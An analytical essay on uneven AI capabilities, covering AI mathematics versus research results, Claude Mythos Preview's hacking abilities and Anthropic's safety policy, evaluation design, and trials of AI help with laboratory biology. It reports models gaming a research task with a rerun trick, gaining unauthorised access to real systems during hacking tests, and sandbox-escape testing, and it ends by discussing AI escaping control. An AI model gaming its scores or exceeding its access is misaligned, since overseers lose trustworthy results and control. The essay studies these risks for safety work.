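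*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives examples from both ends of this range. An AI system rewrote a small, heavily used piece of code so that it ran over 15% better than the best human versions. Expert engineers said its strategy was like that of the best people, "but executed better". At the other end, people invented Muon, a training algorithm that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. But Muon dates from October 2024, when AI systems were far weaker, so it provides little evidence about what they can't invent now.

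### How fair is the comparison?

The contrast between mathematics and AI research is real, but these results exaggerate it. We hear much more about the conjectures that AI proved than about the ones it tried and failed to prove. Epoch AI reported the models' failures, and it compared the models to SDPO, a human method chosen because it worked. Most human research ideas don't work, and a typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched SDPO either.

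The systems were different too. PSI used a model that was not public, and Alpöge had months to guide his. Sol and Fable 5 worked alone on a fixed budget, and their developers had both released stronger models by the time the results came out.

Selection can't fully explain the mathematics results. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that one could once have suspected that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. That suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a warning sign decades in advance. I don't think luck alone explains the weaker AI research results either, since even the models that knew about SDPO fell short.

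### Why training could widen the gap

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best when scoring is cheap and accurate. Lean can check a proof without a human judge, and a wrong proof can't pass by luck. Scoring a new training method requires training a model with it, which is slow and expensive and gives a noisy result. If each test took 100 hours of computing, Epoch AI's whole budget would have covered only 30 tests.

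A reliable checker also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each try. In 500 independent tries, it has over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean can identify a correct proof. Without a checker, there might be no reliable way to choose among the attempts, so the chance of submitting a correct proof could stay near 1%. Part of the gap between mathematics and AI research may therefore reflect how easy it is to recognise success, more than how good the model's ideas are.

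The training data are also uneven. Mathematicians publish complete arguments, and a student can learn a lot from reading them. Published AI papers mostly describe what worked and leave out most of the failed experiments and the reasons for dropping them. A model would need that information to learn research judgment. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret.

Developers' priorities also contribute to the gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. But priorities do little to explain why models are weak at AI research, because the leading companies say they are trying to build automated AI researchers. A skill that stays weak even when developers want to improve it is probably hard to train.

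#### A theory of uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, describe some of this mathematically. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Each skill has a direction of change that would improve it fastest, and a step improves the skill to the extent that it goes in that direction. The steps go in directions that increase the reward, so skills that barely affect the reward improve slowly.

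How much one skill benefits from training aimed at another depends on their coupling, the cosine of the angle between their two directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if improving one skill harms the other. If the two skills are equally sensitive to training and all of the effort goes into mathematics, then:

gain in AI research = coupling × gain in mathematics

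With a coupling of 0.8, a gain of 10 units in mathematics brings a gain of 8 in AI research, so the gap grows by 2. With a coupling of 0.2, the gap grows by 8. If effort keeps going only into mathematics, even strong transfer just slows the gap's growth and doesn't close it. But the weaker skill still improves, which could be enough to take both skills past human level.

The theory helps make such points precise, but Shu and Wei report no experiments. Their main theorem is that concentrated training effort leads to uneven gains, which follows almost directly from their assumption that a skill's gain is roughly proportional to the effort it receives. They also measure jaggedness by the spread of the gains, not of the resulting abilities. A training run spent entirely on a model's worst skill would therefore get a high jaggedness score even if it made the model's abilities more even.

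### What could narrow it

A developer can spend more on improving the weaker skill. Parts of research can be turned into training tasks. For instance, a model could try to reproduce a figure from a published paper without seeing the figure, and another model could grade the result. Tools can also make up for a weakness, as Lean does when it catches a mathematical error that the model missed. In research, an experiment-tracking program could count every rerun, which would have exposed the trick that Sol and Fable 5 used.

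AI could help improve its own training. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that has a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Epoch AI's task supports him to some extent, since it ended in a measurable score. But a score that takes days of computing gives much less practice per dollar than a proof checker. AI that speeds up research may also first speed up the kinds of training that already work well.

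The evidence on whether skill in mathematics transfers to AI research is indirect and mixed. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, possibly on an earlier version of the test. This gain in mathematics evidently wasn't enough for Fable 5 to match SDPO. It could still have helped a lot, but Owen and Bye give no score for Opus 4.5 on the same task, so we can't tell.

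Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment is more encouraging. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic in optimisation or physical science and access to the literature, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, though they estimated that a full review would take months. So skills from programming and mathematics seem to carry over to other kinds of theory. But all five areas are fairly close to mathematics. In a sixth, the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has tried.

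The two-copy experiment that could help decide between the "deep" and "contingent" explanations would also give better evidence here if the company did the extra training on checkable problems and the testing on research tasks.

### A delay or a lasting difference?

Open-ended work has looked like a lasting weakness for AI before. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay from Second Thoughts, observed that computers beat people by a vast margin at multiplication, by less at chess and not at all at software engineering. It asked whether the advantage shrinks as tasks get more complex for some fundamental reason or only because AI was at an early stage.

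For software, the answer was mostly the second. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists METR's time horizons for the best models, which rose from about 40 minutes of human work in 2024 to 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026, an 18-fold increase. The same was true of strategy games. Epoch AI reported in October that within six months, the best models had gone from struggling with the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

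These cases show that a weakness can disappear quickly, but, as in mathematics, the results can be checked. A program passes or fails its tests, and a game ends in a win or a loss. The cases are good evidence that weaknesses at checkable tasks are temporary, but much poorer evidence about weaknesses at other tasks.

Office work is a better test because people have to judge it. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a researcher gave an AI system tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. When Hong and colleagues graded models on a wider set of the organisation's real tasks in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and Astra averaged only 65%, at a time when models were proving famous conjectures. The tasks and the grading differed between the two trials, so we can't measure the improvement, but models seem to be getting better at work that has no automatic checker.

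A gap between two skills can be both a delay and a lasting difference. Suppose AI systems are always as good at AI research as they were at mathematics a year earlier. Then any particular weakness at research lasts only a year, but the gap never closes. If progress in mathematics keeps speeding up, the gap grows even though the delay stays the same. So people who say that weaknesses are temporary and people who say that AI will remain jagged could both be right.

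Intuition about which weaknesses will last is also unreliable. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz reports that the week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

The weakness at testing new training methods is probably temporary, because the results are measurable, companies have good reason to pay for models to practice, and models are already good at the engineering. Models could take longer to learn to choose worthwhile questions and interpret ambiguous results, because the feedback is slower and experts disagree about it. Owen and Bye plan to expand their test and repeat it. Each time, they will need a new human discovery that the models can't have read about, and ideally some human researchers working with the same budget.

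## Claude Mythos Preview: a sudden rise in one dangerous capability

Hacking draws on programming, one of the skills that AI developers have worked hardest to improve. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require this restriction, because it had no capability threshold for hacking.

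### How a safety framework works

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set separate capability thresholds for each domain in advance. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

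For each threshold, Anthropic had to work out how an attacker could cause harm and then test the model for the skills this would take. The testers used versions of the model without safety training, since a model that refuses to answer can look less able than it is. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection against model theft.

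GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like this became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the choice of domains matters beyond any one company.

The 2025 policy mentioned hacking but set no threshold for it. Anthropic listed it as a capability that needed continuing assessment, and thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. It also said it would consider tiered or phased access to such models.

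Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has no threshold for hacking. Two of its four thresholds are for making known and new chemical or biological weapons. The other two are for AI systems that could carry out sabotage because people rely on them heavily, and for automating research.

### What the tests found

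Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview's abilities and safety, compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers this benchmark informative enough for the best models. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

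The difference was much larger in a test based on the Firefox browser. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a formal version of the test, which had 250 trials and left out some of the browser's normal defences, Mythos Preview produced working exploits very reliably. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, so the result is weaker evidence than 250 independent trials would be. But Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws.

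Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours, though the network had no active defences. The model failed in another simulation, which involved an industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer for testing). Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it run longer might achieve more.

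The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reached a similar conclusion. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks, in a field where models were already improving quickly.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic states in a footnote that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The decision resembled the tiered access that the company had said it would consider in 2025, but Anthropic used its own judgement after seeing the results. Another company with the same results and the same policy could have released the model.

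Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic estimates that this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

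Anthropic had therefore removed the dangerous capability from the product, but the model still had it. Someone who tested the hacking ability of the public version of Fable 5 would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. That is a reasonable way to test the filters, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 could do if someone got around them.

### Was it really a jump?

Some security experts thought the restriction was a marketing stunt. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Anthropic's case for withholding the model would be weaker if older models could already do much the same.

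Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the most thorough answer. It treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

To measure exploit-building, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking version of its capabilities index and compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was almost certainly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain. The estimate is about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

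Many people had missed it, for two reasons. Several of the first comparisons with GPT-5.5 used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Others used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much better, and newer, harder benchmarks showed the difference.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because every public benchmark for this skill had become too easy. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and that much extra searching would probably have found many more flaws even with an older model.

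The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but this result suggests that the earlier tools had found most of what Mythos Preview could find there.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. The clearer improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Both save defenders a lot of time.

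The jump was therefore uneven within hacking itself. A developer that set a single threshold for hacking and tested only the ability to find flaws could have concluded that little had changed.

### Would a general score have given warning?

General ability also rose quickly with Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen at a steady rate for some time, then began to rise faster. The new rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on when Anthropic took the change to have begun. Mythos Preview's score is imprecise because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

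This would have shown Anthropic that something unusual had happened, but not that hacking was the main danger. Anthropic also could not have had it before the hacking results, because both required testing the new model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes earlier signs that were specific to hacking, including a notable jump when Opus 4.6 came out in February.

A single capability can also become dangerous while overall progress stays on trend. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was about as capable as we should expect, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability had become dangerous.

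We can use the one-factor model to work out how much a general score is likely to miss. Suppose the general factor explains half of the variance in a domain such as hacking. The other half is specific to that domain, so its standard deviation is:

√(1 − 0.5) = 0.71

Someone who predicts a model's hacking ability from its general score will therefore typically be wrong by 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 1 for someone who guesses the average. The general score explains half the variance in hacking ability, but using it reduces the typical error by only 29%.

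For safety, the largest surprise matters more than the typical one. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest upward surprise among ten domains averages 1.54 × 0.71, or about 1.1 standard deviations. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Number of domains | Largest surprise if the general factor explains 50% | Largest surprise if it explains 80% |
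|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Epoch AI estimated the first component at about 50% across ordinary benchmarks and Zhu estimated it at about 79%, so the two columns cover a plausible range. Nobody has good estimates of it for dangerous skills.

The calculation assumes that we know each model's general ability exactly, that this ability explains the same share of the variation in every domain, and that the parts specific to each domain are unrelated and follow a bell curve. The standard deviations describe differences among AI models, not among people. If related domains such as hacking and programming tend to rise together, the largest surprise will be smaller on average. It will be larger if the general score is inaccurate or if a developer has trained the model unusually hard in one domain.

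A general score is more useful when a model is far below every threshold. Suppose the score predicts that a model is two standard deviations below the threshold in each of ten domains. If the general factor explains half the variance, the chance that the model has crossed at least one threshold is about 2%. If the predicted level is one standard deviation below, the chance is 56%. A low general score can therefore justify skipping expensive tests, but once a model is fairly close to the thresholds, the developer has to test every domain.

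### The rising floor

Morris and colleagues defend general scores as an early warning. They call a model's general level of ability its floor, and argue that dangerous peaks in particular abilities become more likely as the floor rises. Specialised skills build on general ones, and a complicated attack usually requires several abilities, so one weak skill can hold back a model that is strong elsewhere.

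The calculation supports them. Moving one standard deviation closer to the thresholds raised the chance of a crossing from 2% to 56%, even though the surprises were no larger. A developer whose general scores are climbing quickly should expect to cross a threshold in some area.

But Morris and colleagues also say that anyone who tracks only the floor could be surprised by a peak. In January 2026, ten weeks before the Mythos announcement, they gave the example of an unexpected jump in automated flaw-finding that puts power grids or banks at risk before defenders are ready. So they don't really disagree with people who want to test every domain. A general score can help a developer decide when to test, but the developer still needs separate tests to find out where the danger is.

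Anthropic's 2025 policy used a broad score in roughly this way. Anthropic had to run a full set of tests if a model's results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would normally bring, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, it didn't have to test further, although the official responsible for the policy could still order more tests.

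Such a trigger can miss a large rise in one domain because it averages across domains. If ten domains count equally and a model improves by three standard deviations in only one of them, the average rises by just 0.3 standard deviations, which evaluators could easily mistake for routine progress.

A better trigger would also respond to a jump in any single domain. Epoch AI's domain indexes show how to detect such a jump, because they use the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general ability would suggest. The hacking index includes many benchmarks that the general index lacks, so it provides partly independent information. But even a model with no unusually strong domain can be dangerous if its general ability is high enough, so the developer still has to compare the model's score in each domain with that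 domain's threshold.

### Domains nobody tests

The rise in hacking ability was fairly easy to detect because the AI Security Institute had been testing models for it since 2023, and Anthropic had hacking tests ready although it had set no threshold for hacking. A similar rise in a domain that nobody tests could go unnoticed until someone used the capability.

The 2025 policy required Anthropic to make a compelling case that no untested threat carried a substantial risk. This aim is sensible but very hard to achieve, because a developer can't list dangers it hasn't thought of. The policy left out persuasion on the grounds that researchers didn't yet understand it well enough. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic says it concentrates on a few especially important catastrophic risks.

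If ten domains are equally likely to produce the largest surprise and a developer tests four of them, the largest surprise will be in an untested domain 60% of the time. Developers should do better than this because they choose the domains that worry them most, but the domains with the worst possible outcomes aren't necessarily the ones where ability will jump next. Morris and colleagues also point out that a model may have important abilities that people lack, which a list based on human psychology would omit.

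One partial remedy is to let outsiders explore a model without telling them what to look for. Anthropic gave several partners early access to Mythos Preview this way, though it asked them to focus on broad areas such as hacking. A developer can also ask its own staff to report anything surprising. Anthropic's employees had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement.

Separate thresholds can also miss dangers that arise from a combination of abilities. Incidents during hacking tests led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model that ignores its instructions can do far more damage if it is also an excellent hacker, even if it hasn't crossed a threshold in any single domain. The commentary *Anthropic's August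 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that hacking has no chapter of its own in the risk report but accounts for more of the report's changes than anything else.

### When to retest, and the cost of wide coverage

Anthropic at first planned to test its models every three months. In October 2024 it changed this to every six months. Anthropic explains that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that the extra time had improved the results. More frequent testing had left its teams less time to improve their methods.

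Six months is a long time between tests if ability can jump. Suppose a developer tests a model that is exactly on the trend, and six months later its next model is seven months ahead of the trend. The developer will then find 13 months' worth of progress, so a safety margin designed for six months of steady progress would be less than half as wide as needed.

It therefore makes sense to test after large changes as well as at fixed intervals. The current policy partly does this by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. Developers also need to repeat the important tests on the version they plan to release. Anyone who relied on tests of the early version of Mythos Preview would have concluded that the model was no better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

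Testing a wide range of capabilities is expensive. Good tests in biology, for instance, require experts and trials with human participants, and developers have to replace tests that become too easy. Testing can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, and the errors are independent, a developer that tests ten domains has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With thirty domains, the chance is 79%. Each false alarm could delay a release or lead to filters that block harmless requests.

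A cheaper approach is to give every new model a short test in many domains and save the expert trials for the domains where it does unexpectedly well or comes near a threshold. Developers could then cover far more domains for the same money. But the short tests must be hard enough to distinguish the best models, and many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 would have been too easy.

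## Biology: high test scores and practical laboratory work

Making a biological weapon requires somebody to do laboratory work, whereas a hacking attack can take place entirely on a computer, where a language model can carry it out alone. A developer assessing whether a model could help make a biological weapon therefore has to find out what people can do with its help, and a written test measures only part of that.

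### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 21.6% for experts (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts.

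The 61% figure excludes questions the model refused to answer and comes from a version with the biological filters switched off. It measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. Progress was also uneven within biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra in virology, but lower on a test of molecular biology and on one of highly specialised knowledge.

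In a laboratory, virologists can try again, change one thing at a time and ask a colleague, so the experts' score of 21.6% doesn't mean that they fail at four fifths of their experiments.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest published trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The group recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language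 models.

The participants then worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio or p-value |
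|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (one of the three) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| A typical task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Models made no detectable difference to the main measure, but the trial had only nine successes in total and could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Doubling the odds of success would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

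The pooled estimate in the last row makes better use of the data and suggests a modest benefit, though the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of the time did not triple a beginner's chance of success at a typical task, and weak evidence about smaller effects.

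The models in the trial are now old. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that rigorous long trials don't fit companies' release schedules, but still recommends running one every six months. It also says that we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

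Other evidence points to larger benefits, mostly for work that ends in a written answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That finding is worrying, but on its own it doesn't show how many of those novices would have succeeded without the model.

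These ratios measure different things, so we can't compare them exactly. But professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Why tests and trials can disagree

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A model that communicates mostly in text may be bad at teaching it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work.

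However, tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than the researchers expected. They had thought it would make growing cells hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

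The user's knowledge also matters. Experts write the questions for tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, so the questions use the right terms and include the details that matter. A beginner may leave out a crucial detail and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often divided up the work, steered the AI and reviewed its answers critically, while novices more often copied the answers or left the task to the AI.

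Using the models more didn't solve this problem. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, but those who uploaded more images or exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

Written tests also reward recall, which is one of the models' strengths, and they state the problem, which laboratory researchers have to work out for themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. Knowing a fact and realising that it matters therefore seem to be separate skills, although the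 criteria come from one laboratory's decisions, so some choices marked wrong may have been reasonable.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images.

#### Bad advice from the models

All of these explanations assume that the models gave good advice and that participants had difficulty using it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, shows that this assumption was often false. It examines one of the core tasks, in which participants had to make a plan on a computer before doing any physical work.

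Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, according to their notebooks. In their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination of materials and 4 used a wrong method. The original analysis had made it look as if most people had a good plan but lacked the manual skill to carry it out, because 56 had asked for the correct materials and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of those 56 had also asked for wrong materials.

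| | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | – |
| Had a workable plan | 29 | 48% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

About half of these people therefore failed at the planning stage, before their manual skill mattered. If everyone had started with a workable plan and the success rate in carrying it out had stayed at 41%, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

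Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial would probably find a larger benefit, but we can't tell from the old transcripts how much larger.

### The weak-link model

A laboratory project with several stages is a weak-link task: it succeeds only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent, we can multiply their chances:

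chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose a person working with a model has a 0.99 chance of success at each of four steps and a 0.2 chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is 0.99⁴ × 0.2, or about 19%. Perfecting the first four steps would raise this only to 20%. Improving the chance of success at the fifth step to 0.8 would raise the overall chance to about 77%.

The same improvement looks much smaller on a test that averages the five skills. The table adds a third profile with the same average as the first but no weak step.

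| Chance of success at each step | Average skill | All five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.2 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.8 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 0.83 at every step | 0.83 | 40% |

The chance of success quadrupled as the average rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but an evaluator who followed only the average might think little had changed. The same average can also correspond to a 19% or a 40% chance of success, depending on how uneven the skills are.

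Unevenness does less harm when strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. In an exam marked by total score, a student can lose most of the points in one subject and still pass. The four-skill index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab adds abilities together in the same way, so it can overrate a very uneven system.

In some tasks, one success is enough. Someone trying to break into a computer network might have five independent ways in, each with a 20% chance of working, which gives a 67% chance that at least one works. If the chance for just one of them rises to 99%, the attacker is almost certain to get in. A single outstanding skill is immediately useful in a task like this, but in a weak-link task it may make almost no difference until the weakest step improves.

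#### When the multiplication is wrong

People can often repeat a step. If each try has an independent 20% chance of success, seven tries give a 79% chance of at least one success. Easy retries can therefore make a difficult step likely to succeed without any improvement in skill. But the person has to recognise a success, and the tries have to differ, because repeating the same wrong plan will fail every time. Participants in the Active Site trial had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and many still had a wrong plan at the end.

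Success at one step may also predict success at another. If the same careful half of a group succeeds at each of two steps, 50% can do both, but multiplying the two success rates gives 25%. Since people's abilities are positively correlated, multiplying average success rates will usually underestimate how many people can complete a whole project.

Under this model, the Active Site trial may be a poor guide to how much AI helps people with laboratory training. Suppose a project needs both a good plan and good laboratory work, and an AI model raises the chance of a good plan from 0.5 to 0.95. For a beginner with a 0.1 chance of doing the laboratory work correctly, overall success rises from 5% to 9.5%. For a trained person with a 0.8 chance, it rises from 40% to 76%. Both improve by a factor of 1.9, but the trained person gains 36 percentage points and the beginner gains 4.5. GovAI recommends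 starting to pilot trials with experts now, because such trials will be much harder to design.

### "It can't do that part"

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks one skill that a dangerous task requires. This can be a good argument for a weak-link task. If the missing step has a 1% chance of success, the whole project has at most a 1% chance, however good the model is at everything else. For the same reason, a developer or government can reduce the danger by making one necessary step harder.

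But besides a low score on the missing skill, the argument needs evidence that the task requires the skill, that no one and nothing else will supply it, and that the model won't soon acquire it.

A user could already have laboratory skill. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates can't do every kind of laboratory work, and hardly any would want to cause harm, but basic laboratory skill is not rare. Even without such a degree, nine of the 153 beginners in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience isn't an absolute barrier. They might not have managed the whole process alone, though, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project.

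A tool or another model could also supply abilities that a language model lacks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can run some specialised biological design software, so the language model doesn't need all of that software's abilities itself. It also gives early examples of AI choosing experiments while people do the physical work, and says machines may eventually do more of that work. Developers have begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 includes an outside group's measurement of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

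The reanalysis of the trial shows that a safety argument based on a model's weakness may not hold for the next version. In mid-2025, it was largely true that models were safe partly because they gave bad advice on a necessary planning step, but within about a year, newer models had stopped making several of the mistakes. An evaluator whose case for safety rests on one weak skill should test that skill in every new version, with whatever tools and help a determined user could get.

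GovAI also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. This makes sense if a single improvement can quadruple the chance of success, because the developer may have little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the danger itself.

### Can an uneven system act alone?

Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI system with serious gaps in its abilities arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one whose abilities are all about equally good. A system with such gaps may need people to fill them before it can carry out a complex plan across several fields, and those people would have more chances to notice what it was doing and stop it.

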